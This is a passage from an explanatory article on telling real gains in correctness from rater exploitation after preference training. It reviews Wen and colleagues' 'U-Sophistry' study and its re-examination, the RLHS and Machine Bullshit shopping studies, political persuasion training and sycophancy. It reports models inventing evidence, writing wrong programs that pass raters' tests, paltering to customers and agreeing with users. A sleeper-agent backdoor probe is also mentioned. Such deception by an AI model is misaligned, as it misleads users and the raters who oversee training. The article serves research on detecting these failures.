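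A second objection is that leniency has benefits. Raters in the example rejected 30% of the before model's correct answers but only 20% of the after model's. Among 100 answers from the after model, they approved five or six more correct answers and about seven more wrong ones than they would have at the before model's approval rates. That trade may be acceptable to someone choosing a restaurant, but probably not to someone about to run a program on a company's accounts. However, this objection concerns how much harm the leniency does, and a model can exploit raters even when the harm is small.

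The more serious difficulty is establishing what caused the added leniency. It counts as exploitation if the features that produce it don't track correctness and the model learned them in training because they won approval. S and F alone can't establish the second condition, so researchers still need a comparison with a control model rewarded for correct answers.

### What wrong gold labels do to the false positive rate

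These calculations all assume the gold labels are correct. Some are wrong, and even a few errors can make a real improvement look like exploitation. In the next example, each model gives 1,000 answers, and 5% of the gold labels are wrong in each direction. Training makes the model more accurate, but raters approve 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones both before and after it.

| | Before | After |
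|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 500 | 900 |
| Wrong answers | 500 | 100 |
| Wrong answers labelled wrong | 475 | 95 |
| Correct answers labelled wrong | 25 | 45 |
| Approved answers among those labelled wrong | 210 | 74 |
| Apparent false positive rate | 42% | 53% |

The false positive rate seems to rise by 11 points, although raters treat right and wrong answers exactly as before. After preference training, the model makes so few errors that almost a third of its answers labelled wrong are correct, and raters approve most of those.

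The remedy comes from medicine. A screening test misses some sick people and wrongly flags some healthy ones, so the share of positive tests is a poor estimate of how common a disease is. Rogan and Gladen gave the correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). Applied to gold labels, it is

true share correct = (share labelled correct + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

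Sensitivity is the share of correct answers labeled correct, and specificity is the share of wrong answers labeled wrong. Both are 0.95 here. Of the after model's answers, 86% are labeled correct, so the true share is (0.86 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05), or 90%, which leaves 100 wrong answers.

Researchers can then repeat the calculation for the approved answers alone. Raters approved 760 of the after model's answers, and 686 of those have a "correct" label. The correction raises 686 to 720, so the other 40 approved answers were wrong. Dividing those 40 by the model's 100 wrong answers gives the actual false positive rate, 40%.

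This second step assumes that the labels are no less reliable for answers that raters approve. The assumption fails if the people who supply the gold labels miss the same errors as the raters. Wrong answers that both groups accept then count as correct approvals, and exploitation looks like a gain in correctness. Wen and colleagues' reading task avoids part of this problem, because the labels identified the correct choice before either model wrote an argument for it. Their programming task is more exposed, because a test suite can miss bugs, and raters may well miss the same ones.

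The labels may also be less reliable for one model than for the other. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues advise estimating sensitivity and specificity separately for each group when errors differ between groups (*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*). Researchers would therefore have experts recheck a sample of labels for each model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) raises the same issue for evaluations in which a language model is the judge. Researchers can reuse one set of checks across several models only if the judge is equally reliable on all of them.

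The samples for these checks need to be fairly large. Edwards and colleagues correct an HIV rate of 5.3% from rapid tests to 2.4%, but the standard error is 3.7 points, partly because they had data on specificity from only 32 people. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) measures how often models recommend items that aren't in a catalog. It estimates specificity for one catalog from three labels, and three of its four corrected rates fall below zero. The correction also becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because the labels are then hardly better than guesses.

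### Splitting side-by-side choices

When raters choose between two answers, there is no approval rate to split, but researchers can still use gold labels to sort the pairs by whether both answers are correct, only one is, or neither is. A win for the after model means something different in each case.

Signal detection theory can predict how the leniency in the first example would appear in such pairs. Assume that the after model's answers make stronger impressions, and that the rater picks whichever answer makes the stronger one. Put the average impression of the before model's wrong answers at 0. To produce the S and F in the example, the before model's correct answers must average 0.78, the after model's wrong answers 0.38 and its correct answers 1.09. The after model's answer then wins with probability

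Φ( difference in average impressions / √2 )

where Φ is the reverse of z and turns standard deviations back into a proportion. The shares of pairs in the table are one possible set that fits 50% correct answers before training and 55% after it.

| Pair | Share of pairs | After model wins | Meaning of a win for the after model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 40% | 59% | The rater liked something other than correctness |
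| Both wrong | 35% | 61% | The error was more appealing, or less serious |
| Only the after model correct | 15% | 78% | The rater picked the correct answer |
| Only the before model correct | 10% | 39% | The rater picked a wrong answer over a correct one |

Overall, the preference-trained model wins about 60% of the comparisons. It would win 52.5% if raters always picked the correct answer when only one was correct and otherwise chose at random. Only about 12 of the 60 percentage points come from comparisons where its answer was correct and the other model's was wrong.

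Pairs in which both answers are correct are the least worrying, because the preferred answer may be clearer or more complete, and a preference for clarity is a good reason to train on preferences. Pairs in which both answers are wrong are better evidence of exploitation, though a rater may reasonably prefer a nearly correct answer to nonsense.

Pairs with only one correct answer directly test how well raters tell correct answers from incorrect ones. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, a forced choice involves no criterion and so measures only sensitivity, as long as raters don't favour one of the alternatives from the start. An appealing style breaks that condition. In the table, the correct answer wins 78% of the time when the after model wrote it, but only 61% when the before model did. The gap reflects how much raters favour the after model's style. The average, about 70%, is close to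 what raters with a d′ of 0.75 would achieve if both models' answers were equally appealing.

Most pairs in a typical sample may be of one kind, so researchers sometimes choose the proportions themselves. Wen and colleagues' raters judged answers one at a time, but the researchers sorted the questions in a similar way. They chose 100 questions that both models had answered correctly, 100 that both had answered wrongly, and 50 that only one had answered correctly. They then reweighted the verdicts to estimate the overall rates, because the level of correctness in the sample depended on the proportions they had chosen.

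An approval gain can't be split into parts if the study collected only preferences. A 60% win rate is consistent with the example above. It could also occur if raters always recognized a correct answer, and the after model never did worse than its predecessor and was right on an extra 20% of questions. The after model would then win all of that 20% and half of the remaining 80%. The same win rate could occur if the two models were correct equally often but raters preferred the after model's formatting in 60% of pairs, regardless of which answers were correct. Collecting more preferences would make the 60% estimate more precise but wouldn't help distinguish these explanations.

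If researchers have kept the answers, they can add gold labels later and sort the pairs. To get S and F, they would also have to ask raters whether each answer is correct.

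## The study that found approval rising without correctness, and the dispute over it

Wen and colleagues asked raters whether each answer was correct and compared their verdicts with gold labels, so their results show whether the extra approval went to correct or incorrect answers. Other researchers often cite the study as evidence that ordinary preference training teaches models to mislead people. Wen and colleagues called this effect "U-Sophistry", with the U standing for unintended. In earlier experiments, researchers had made models misleading on purpose, for instance by prompting them to deceive people or training them on malicious examples. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether a model would learn to mislead raters when its developers did nothing to encourage it. The dispute is mainly about whether their own training encouraged it.

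### Two tasks and three rewards

The reading task used QuALITY, a set of comprehension questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words. Each question has four options, but Wen and colleagues kept only the correct one and the wrong one that had attracted the most votes. For the model before preference training, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a pretrained model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, on 531 answers and arguments from an earlier study of debate.

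The programming task used APPS, a set of difficult algorithmic problems. The researchers fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder-7B, another model of the same size, on 2,148 reference solutions. They then used PPO to train three "after" models, each with a different reward.

Two of the three rewards were for the reading task. The task-specific reward came from a reward model trained on 8,525 human judgments of answers and their supporting arguments, some written by people and some by GPT-4. The general reward came from a reward model trained on 38,716 choices from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt and pick the better of two models' answers. The general reward is the closest of the three to commercial practice because it reflects what people like in a chatbot, rather than anything specific to reading comprehension.

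The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded the model for passing two simple tests. Raters in the pilot study had written an average of 2.4 tests per program, and the researchers chose the two that the model's programs passed most often before preference training.

### The raters and what they were paid for

The researchers hired 45 people for the reading task through Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work. Each person judged ten arguments as training. The researchers then dropped people who were often wrong, especially those who agreed with whatever the model argued, and kept 35. Most of these were teachers, writers, editors or college students, and all were native English speakers. For the programming task they hired 20 people, mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering, and kept 10. They removed people whose verdicts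 read like ChatGPT's, or who rejected programs because their own tests were badly formatted. The interface also blocked copying so that nobody could paste a program into a chatbot. Because the screening removed the least sceptical readers, an unscreened group would probably have approved even more wrong answers.

At about 240 words a minute, a person can read less than a fifth of a typical passage in the three minutes allowed, so even good readers had to skim or search for the part that the model's argument mentioned.

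Raters on the reading task earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 otherwise. On the programming task, pay also depended on the rater's stated confidence. A correct verdict paid $9 at full certainty and $4 at 75% confidence, a wrong one paid $1 and $2 respectively, and "unsure" paid $2. A rater who thought a program had a 60% chance of being correct would therefore earn an average of $5.80 by approving it with full certainty, $3.20 by approving it at 75% confidence, and $2 by answering "unsure". The researchers wanted to discourage "unsure" and warned that the confidence levels are not true probabilities. But the scale paid the same for a correct rejection as for a correct approval, so it gave raters no reason to approve more of one model's answers.

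The researchers assigned questions at random, and each rater judged answers from both models without knowing which model wrote them. Raters could not judge the same question twice, but this rule did not stop them from carrying an impression of a model's style from one question to the next.

### Where the extra approval went

| | Reading, general reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
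|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval rate (points) | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
| Change in correctness (points) | −1.8 | little change | little change |
| Raters' error rate, before and after | 40.8%, 48.2% | 42.9%, 58.5% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| False positive rate, before and after | 46.7%, 70.2% | 41.0%, 65.1% | 29.6%, 47.9% |
| Raters who made more errors on the after model | 76% | 71% | 90% |

The error rate counts both wrong answers that were approved and correct answers that were not. The false positive rates cover only questions that both models got wrong. The 24.1-point rise on the reading task reported in the abstract comes from the task-specific reward, while the most prominent chart shows the general reward.

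With the general reward, correctness fell from about 52% to about 50%, the rate expected from guessing between two options. Before preference training, the programming model solved about 35% of its problems.

The changes in approval, errors and correctness are enough to work out which answers received the extra approval. When raters approve one more wrong answer, approvals and errors both rise by one. When they approve one more correct answer, approvals rise by one and errors fall by one. Let ΔA, ΔE and Δp be the changes in the approval rate, the error rate and the share of correct answers. As shares of all answers,

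extra wrong answers approved = (ΔA + ΔE − Δp) / 2

extra correct answers approved = (ΔA − ΔE + Δp) / 2

The Δp terms account for the change in how many correct answers were available to approve. For the general reward, the first formula gives 9.3 points and the second gives 0.1, so almost all of the gain in approval came from wrong answers. The same is true for programming if correctness did not change, because approval and errors rose by nearly the same amount.

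With the task-specific reward, and again assuming no change in correctness, approved wrong answers rose by about 11 points and approved correct answers fell by about 5. The average formula for splitting approval gains would show both changes, but the 6-point rise in approval alone would not. Raters had become more willing to approve wrong answers and worse at telling them from correct ones.

The raters' error rates show the same thing. About half of the reading answers were correct. Raters judging the task-specific model were wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with about 50% for tossing a coin. In programming, someone who rejected every program unread would have been wrong about 35% of the time. Raters did only slightly better than that with the before model, and considerably worse with the after model.

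Wen and colleagues reported 150 hours of human evaluation, enough time for little more than one judgment per answer. If the judgments are independent, the difference between two approval rates based on 250 answers each has a standard error of about 4.5 points, and reweighting the sample makes it larger. The 6-point rise on its own is therefore weak evidence against chance, the 9.4-point rise is moderate evidence, and the 14.3-point rise is fairly strong evidence. The false positive rates are based on about 100 questions each, so the standard error of their difference is about 7 points. They rose by 18 to 24 points, or 2.7 to 3.5 standard errors.

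The two reading comparisons share a before model, which gives another indication of the noise. That model's false positive rate was 41.0% in one comparison and 46.7% in the other, on different sets of questions. This difference is far too small to explain the rises after training.

### Checks on the raters

To check whether a few gullible raters had produced the increase in errors, Wen and colleagues compared each rater's error rate on the two models. Most raters did worse on the after model in all three settings, and paired t-tests gave p-values of 0.003 for each reading reward and 0.049 for programming. The programming result is borderline, though there were only ten raters. If each had been equally likely to do better or worse, a split at least as lopsided as nine to one would occur about 2% of the time.

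These tests make it unlikely that the result depends on which raters the researchers hired. But reinforcement learning from the same starting model can turn out differently each time, and a t-test across raters can't measure that variation.

The programming data suggest that raters did not put less effort into judging the after model. They spent an average of 558 seconds on its programs, compared with 540 on the before model's, and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety, but still made more errors. In the reading task, time spent can't reveal a difference in effort because raters used the full three minutes for both models.

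Raters were also more confident in some of their mistakes after the model's preference training. On the reading task, they said they were certain about more of the wrong answers. On the programming task, the increase was mainly at 75% confidence. Wen and colleagues suggest that the students knew the problems were hard and hesitated to call any program free of bugs. If so, they gave up some pay, because the pay scale favoured claiming certainty.

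### A control rewarded for correct answers

To separate the effect of the reward from that of PPO, Wen and colleagues trained control models with the gold labels as the reward. The reading model received reward only for choosing the correct option, and the programming model only for passing every test. Raters then judged answers to 160 of the original 250 questions.

Correctness rose, which suggests that the training code could produce improvement when the reward favored it. Approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than with the other rewards. PPO alone therefore doesn't explain the large increases in false approval.

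The reading control, however, does not isolate the effect of rewarding correctness. Its reward depended only on the option chosen, so training did nothing to improve its arguments. Raters found the arguments unconvincing and often chose "I'm not sure" instead of approving the answer. False approval could have stayed low because the control was rewarded for correctness or because it had no incentive to argue well, so the low rate does not show that the control was more honest.

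Programming provides a better control, because the program is the whole answer. Raters became more confident in the control's programs, and their confidence matched the programs' correctness more closely. This supports the view that a reward based on two easy tests, rather than further training alone, caused the rise in false approval.

### What made wrong answers convincing

In the reading task, the model invented evidence both before and after preference training. The invented evidence was more convincing after training, whereas before it was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. When asked about the effects of redirecting funds to open-access journals, the trained model chose the wrong option and supported it with invented statistics about economic returns. The rater agreed with the answer and gave the statistics as a reason.

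The model also argued more consistently after preference training. In one case, raters noticed that the model from before training started by defending one option and drifted into defending the other. A rater can spot that contradiction without opening the story, but to see that a consistent argument supports the wrong option, the rater has to find the relevant passage, and three minutes may not be enough.

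In programming, the after model's wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests that a rater wrote, while the before model's typically failed the first. The after model's programs were also harder to follow because they had more complicated branching and fewer helper functions, which divide a program into small named parts. Raters who couldn't follow the logic relied on tests, the kind of check that the reward had trained the model to pass. In one pair of wrong programs, the before model's passed 58% of the full test suite and the after model's passed 27%, yet only the after model's passed every test the rater wrote.

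Some of these features would be welcome in a correct answer. Consistency makes a sound argument easier to follow, and a program is better without careless errors on edge cases. But incoherence and obvious bugs had been the easiest signs of a mistake for raters to spot, and training can remove them without making the answer correct.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong answers by training a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input. An earlier probe had picked out the flawed programs of a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared in the prompt. That probe scored 99.3% on a measure where guessing gives 50%, but a similar probe did little better than guessing on the preference-trained model. Perhaps the sleeper agent's training had built in a distinction between flawed and ordinary programs,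 while the preference-trained model had learned to exploit raters' weaknesses without internally representing its answers as wrong.

### What the re-examination found

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll originally wanted to extend the study to feedback from AI systems. In their ICLR Blogposts article, they describe starting with a rerun of the reading task using the general reward. As in the original study, the reward rose and correctness fell somewhat. But about 98% of a trained model's answers named the same option, either A or B. The SFT model that Wen and colleagues had released with their code already chose B 88.5% of the time.

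A possible explanation is that the training code cut each story after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Llama 2 can handle 4,096 tokens, so some shortening was unavoidable, but not that much. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o both versions of the stories and asked whether the shortened ones still had enough information to answer the questions. According to GPT-4o, 86% to 88% did not. Its judgments are probably reliable, since it chose the correct option more than 90% of the time when it had the full story.

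This left little room for correctness to improve. A model that answered correctly whenever the excerpt was sufficient and guessed otherwise would be right about 56% or 57% of the time, unless the wording of the options hinted at the answer. Before preference training, the model was already right about 52% of the time. Even an ideal reward could have added only about five points, so it is much less surprising that correctness stayed flat.

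The reward models scored an answer from the question, the two options and the model's argument, without any part of the story. Wen and colleagues had also trained the task-specific reward model without the stories. An appendix table in the original paper lists these inputs, but the main text doesn't discuss the omission.

Without the story, the reward model had almost no way to distinguish real quotations from invented ones, but it could still score how persuasive an argument sounded. The training therefore pushed strongly towards persuasive arguments and hardly at all towards correct answers.

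Programming had a milder version of the problem. The code limited both the problem description and the model's program to 384 tokens, and cut off roughly a third of the descriptions. Chandna and colleagues point out that the length limit may have encouraged dense code, which would help explain why raters struggled to read it. But they would be "somewhat surprised" if the limits accounted for most of the effect in programming.

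### The rerun with full stories

Chandna and colleagues then repaired the version of the reading task that used the general reward. They gave the full story to both the language model and the reward model. To fit it, they replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can handle about 128,000 tokens. They also rewrote the reward model's instructions and had the language model give its reasoning before choosing an option, whereas the original model had chosen first and argued afterwards.

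Correctness now rose from 49% to 72% during the same kind of preference training that had taken it from about 52% to about 50% in the original. The reward rose as well.

Because Chandna and colleagues had changed several things at once, they ran another version that kept the new model and instructions but again shortened the story for the language model and withheld it from the reward model. Correctness stayed close to chance, so the full story was needed for the improvement. But what they call reward hacking, where reward rises while correctness falls, had already disappeared in this version. Either the new model or the new instructions must have removed it, and they didn't test these separately.

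This second result suggests that the original fall in correctness depended on details of the set-up. But it also conflicts with one of Chandna and colleagues' own conclusions, that the missing story information was entirely responsible for reward hacking, because the reward hacking disappeared while the information was still missing.

Their definition of reward hacking is also stricter than the original argument needs. It excludes cases where correctness stays flat at 50%, even though raters could still be approving more wrong answers. The original fall in correctness was only 1.8 points, so whether a rerun shows a small fall or none is weak evidence about whether the resulting model's arguments would fool people.

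The rise to 72% might also have been smaller with a better before model. The repaired before model had the full story and still scored no better than guessing, which Chandna and colleagues attribute mostly to limited work on its supervised fine-tuning. Llama 3.1 may already have been capable of much better answers, and PPO may have brought that ability out. That would still be a real gain in correctness from preference training.

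The rerun covered one of the three settings. Each run took about three days on eight specialized processors, to which the researchers had limited access. They didn't repair and rerun the task-specific reward or the programming task, although they expect the task-specific reward to have the same problems. Most importantly, they measured correctness and the training reward but ran no human evaluation, and no one has measured how often people approve the repaired model's wrong answers.

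### The reply on intent and realism

An earlier version of the re-examination appeared on the forum LessWrong in December 2025, with a reply from the original team. They described the study as a "model organism", a model that researchers build to display a problem so that they can study it. They said they had designed the rewards to be flawed but had not designed the model to mislead humans. They hadn't prompted it to deceive, trained it on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception. They argued that if any reward that a model can exploit counted as intentional, training on human preferences would count too.

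This is a reasonable answer about intent. A developer can unintentionally reward misleading answers by using a judge that fails to recognize them. The exploitation of raters that this comparison tries to detect doesn't depend on what the developer wanted.

This answer is less convincing about what the experiment represents. The original paper claimed to study a "standard RLHF pipeline" and contrasted its methods with the artificial set-ups of earlier work. Readers would not have inferred from this that the model was usually answering questions about text it had never received.

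The team argued that their setup was realistic because popular training software commonly shortens texts, and many companies can't afford to train on long ones even if the largest laboratories can. They also said that withholding the story from the reward model imitated people who don't have time to check a long article.

The second point has some force, since raters can't properly check the answers to many of the questions people ask chatbots. But the human raters in this study could check a little, because they had the story in front of them and could look up a quotation. If even a few raters do that, correct answers earn slightly more approval on average, and a reward model that has the story can learn to favour them. An experiment on ordinary preference training should test whether that small advantage outweighs the appeal of persuasive but wrong answers, but removing the story takes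 most of the advantage away.

The team also pointed to earlier debate studies in which judges lacked the full text. Chandna and colleagues respond that those judges had other help. In the study that supplied the task-specific verdicts, for instance, a tool marked which quotations appeared in the story, so a reward model trained on those verdicts could reasonably learn to favor quotations. Wen and colleagues' training had no such tool, so an invented quotation could earn the same reward as a real one.

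### The human results and the claim about standard training

The re-examination doesn't undermine the measurements of how people judged these answers. Cutting the stories short during training affected which arguments the model learned to write, but the raters still had the full passage when they judged those arguments, and the gold labels were unaffected. In all three settings, raters approved many more of the models' wrong answers after preference training than before it.

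In the study, arguments that earned high scores from a reward model that was not given the story also persuaded people who were. This was not inevitable, since text that earns a high score from a flawed reward may not persuade people at all. The result is good evidence that exploiting an automated judge can carry over to people, at least when the judge has learned from human preferences or imitates the checks human raters make.

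The reading task is weak evidence that standard preference training raises approval without improving correctness. In a typical assistant, developers try to give both the language model and the reward model the material that a question is about. When Chandna and colleagues gave both models this material, correctness improved substantially. The size of the original effect therefore can't be used to estimate the effect in other models, and the contrast between rising approval and flat correctness may largely be due to the missing text.

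Programming is the more useful case because most of the problem descriptions were complete, the control was cleaner, and the effect on approval was the largest of the three. But rewarding a model for passing two easy tests isn't standard RLHF either. It resembles training on tasks that a program can check, with too few tests to catch most mistakes. The result is therefore a more direct reason to worry about that kind of training than about reward models fitted to human preferences.

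Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they doubt that these experiments show how strong that incentive is in ordinary training. Their own results can't settle how strong it is, because an increase in correctness doesn't rule out exploitation. If 72% of answers are correct, preference training could still have made the errors in the other 28% easier or harder to recognize. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have had human raters evaluate the repaired model's answers, or to have repeated the programming evaluation without the length limits.

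## Other studies that set approval against truth or outcomes

Wen and colleagues' raters never found out whether the answers they had approved were correct, but people who act on a chatbot's advice often do, and may then think less of the advice. Other researchers have compared approval with the facts, or with how things turned out for the person, on tasks ranging from buying a television to discussing politics. None of these studies makes the full before-and-after comparison. Some used language models in place of human raters, while others didn't include a model from before preference training or trained for something other than approval.

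### Ratings before and after the outcome

In *RLHS* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues built a simulated shop. A customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and wants to pay as little as possible for it. The customer sees three options but not their features. A chatbot has a list of their features, with some left unspecified, and answers the customer's questions. The customer then buys one option or none.

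The list lets the researchers score the result without asking anyone's opinion. A customer who buys nothing scores 0, and one whose purchase lacks the required feature scores −1. For a suitable purchase, the score is

lowest price of a suitable option / price paid

so someone who pays $1,000 when a suitable television was on sale for $800 scores 0.8. Liang and colleagues call this score true utility, and it does the job of a gold label.

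The researchers trained Meta's Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B on simulated customers' comparisons of the service from two chatbots. In one version, customers compared the service as soon as they had decided what to buy. In the other, which the researchers call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, customers first learned whether the purchase had the feature they needed. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers in both versions, so neither version learned from human judgments.

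Customers who rate a chatbot immediately are partly predicting how their purchase will turn out. The chatbot supplies most of the information for that prediction, so it can raise its rating by making them too hopeful. False promises raise ratings much less when customers give them after learning what they have bought.

With immediate feedback, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose throughout training while their true utility fell. After PPO training of Llama-2-7B, satisfaction averaged 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, and utility averaged −0.71. Only an unsuitable purchase has a utility below zero, so at least 71% of these customers must have bought something without the feature they needed. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction ended at 0.41 and utility at 0.18.

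Liang and colleagues then recruited 200people through the survey platform Prolific to try two versions of Llama-3-8B, both trained with DPO. For each of ten randomly drawn shopping scenarios, they randomly assigned ten people to each model. Participants chose which questions to ask and received replies the model had generated in advance. They decided whether to buy, then rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement. Participants rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item.

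| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were practically the same, with a difference of 0.05 and a standard error of about 0.14 on that difference. But the averages and spreads of the utility scores imply that about half of the people who used the immediate-feedback model bought an unsuitable item, compared with at most about 15% of those who used the hindsight model.

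This supports the idea that people approve of bad advice from a model trained to please. If two models get equal approval but one gives worse advice, people must be rating that model's good advice higher, its bad advice higher, or both. Liang and colleagues also found that people's first ratings correlated with true utility for the hindsight model, but they found no significant correlation for the immediate-feedback model. With only 100 people per model, though, the study could have missed a real but modest correlation.

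The study can't show that approval rose, because nobody rated Llama-3-8B before this training. The hindsight model is a control, similar in purpose to Wen and colleagues' models rewarded for correct answers, and it shows that the timing of the feedback mattered. Each participant used one model in one scenario, so none could compare the two styles. The paper doesn't mention whether participants knew how their model had been trained.

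The evidence also rests on only ten scenarios. Liang and colleagues' tests treat 100 participants as independent and give p-values as small as 0.000000004, but each group of ten chose among the same prepared replies. Participants earned a flat $1.10 and lost no money if they made a bad purchase.

Hindsight feedback, which asks people again after the outcome, catches false promises about the item they bought but can miss what the chatbot left out, because buyers learn nothing about the other items. In one example the researchers published, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two options had them, at $950 and $770. A chatbot trained on hindsight feedback mentioned only the $950 one, and the customer bought it. That customer would find nothing wrong afterwards and might well give a high rating.

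### What the chatbot said, and who was satisfied

In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues compared Llama models' answers before and after training them on immediate feedback. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for what people say without caring whether it is true. The researchers created 3,600 cases from 1,200 shopping scenarios by varying what the chatbot knew about the cheapest option. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B claimed that this option had the feature the customer wanted.

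| Entry in the chatbot's product list | Claimed before training | Claimed after training |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The signal detection measures used for raters also apply to the chatbot if a claim that the feature is present counts as an approval. Its d′ for distinguishing "present" from "absent" cases falls from 2.3 to 1.5, while c moves from about 0 to −1.2. The chatbot's claims to customers became less reliable, but the larger change was in its tendency to say that the feature was present.

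Liang and colleagues also asked the models, in a separate multiple-choice question, whether they believed the option had the feature. They concluded that training had not so much confused the model about the facts as made it less committed to reporting them. They measured this with

Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between the probability the model gives to a statement being true and whether it claims that the statement is true. The index rose by about 0.29. The result needs some care, because a model that says yes to almost everything has claims that hardly vary, and this alone tends to weaken the correlation.

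OpenAI's o3-mini then checked the answers for four kinds of misleading language. In the shop, empty rhetoric rose by 40%, vague qualifiers ("weasel words") by 27%, unverified claims by 56%, and paltering (misleading someone with literally true statements) by 58%. When a customer asked for the cheapest vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, the original model named one at $302. The trained model recommended one at $268 that "may meet your requirement" and praised its bagless design, but didn't mention that its filter type was unspecified.

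Only some of these faults harmed customers. In a regression of true utility on the four kinds of language, paltering was associated with utility 0.49 lower before training and 0.89 lower after. Empty rhetoric had no detectable effect for either model. So a rise in empty rhetoric alone would be poor evidence that a model had learned to lead people into bad decisions.

Satisfaction also rose, with more than 80% of the trained model's answers receiving the top rating of 5. Liang and colleagues describe this as a 48% increase, which means the earlier share was about a third if they meant percentage points, or a little over half if they meant a relative increase.

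The raters were probably simulated by a language model. *Machine Bullshit* doesn't identify them, but its models came from the earlier study, in which a language model played the customers. The error bars cover five evaluation runs, which would be easy to repeat with a simulated customer but expensive with people. The ratings also look higher than the human ones. If 80% of them are 5, the average is at least 4.2, whereas people gave the immediate-feedback version of Llama-3-8B an average of 3.74.

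*Machine Bullshit* includes two human studies, with 1,200 and 300 participants, but they tested o3-mini's labels, not satisfaction. People in the larger study agreed only slightly with one another about which answers contained each kind of bullshit. The majority's label matched o3-mini's in 70% to 90% of cases, depending on the kind. People in the smaller study saw o3-mini's reasoning first and agreed with it about 90% of the time, though Liang and colleagues acknowledge that seeing it probably influenced them.

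The 48% figure therefore reflects the training reward more than human approval, because the model was trained to please a simulated customer and then rated by one. Liang and colleagues had earlier checked their simulation against people, and in all ten scenarios most of the 30 participants preferred the same chatbot as the simulated customer. Ten matches out of ten are compatible with a true agreement rate as low as about 74%. People and the simulated customer could also prefer the same chatbot but give it different scores.

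There are two other reasons not to apply the shop results to chatbots in general. The original models' sample answers read like those of a finished assistant, so they had probably been through preference training already. The increases were also much smaller outside the shop, at 8% to 10% in a test of 100 other assistant roles and 4% to 10% on political questions.

### Training for persuasion

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, trained models to change people's minds, whereas the chatbot in the shop learned to mislead customers because doing so improved its ratings. Across three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade most of them of a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after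 the conversation. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing the final ratings of people the models tried to persuade with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

The clearest before-and-after comparison used two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. The baseline versions were trained on general conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues then tried two kinds of persuasion training, separately and together. The first was supervised fine-tuning on about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment. The second used a reward model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict changes in belief. At each turn, the language model generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect, a method called best-of-n sampling.

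Selecting replies with the reward model increased persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy by 4.9 points but did not significantly increase persuasion. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims across the whole study, and its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

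People moved further towards a position when the model argued for it less accurately. This resembles a rise in approval of wrong answers, but the training rewarded replies for changing the person's opinion, whether or not the person liked them. On a political question, the easiest way to win approval may be to agree with the person, which would earn no reward here because it leaves their opinion unchanged. The models also had instructions to persuade, which Wen and colleagues' models did not.

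The measures also differ. The political positions had no reference answer, so a shift towards a well-supported view counted the same as a shift towards a mistaken one. Participants rated the position rather than the chatbot, so liking a model's style could affect the result only by changing their political opinion.

Approving an answer is most like being persuaded by it when a rater has to decide whether the answer is correct. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, a rater would approve a wrong answer largely because its argument was convincing. Hackenburg and colleagues' results make it more plausible that selecting convincing text can reduce accuracy, but they don't show how much accuracy is lost when people reward answers for being helpful.

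They also do not show that false claims made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told the 405-billion-parameter model to use fabricated information, its inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 points, but it became no more persuasive. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims did not add to persuasion after the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. When models included more facts and figures, they persuaded people more and tended to make more mistakes.

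Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Selection by the reward model raised persuasion by 2.3 points but added only 1.15 claims per conversation, which at that rate would explain about a sixth of the gain. The rest must have come from something else, perhaps better-chosen claims or more convincing wording.

OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. That loss of accuracy was much larger than the reward model's 2.2 points, though it came from training that had no stated connection with persuasion. This is the study's closest equivalent to a before-and-after comparison of a commercial model. But OpenAI hadn't disclosed everything that changed between the two versions, so nobody outside the company can attribute the difference to preference training.

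### Agreement with the user

A sycophantic model shifts its answers towards the user's opinion. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found this behaviour in five AI assistants. They also studied human comparisons of the kind that developers use for preference training. Other things being equal, people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views, and they sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

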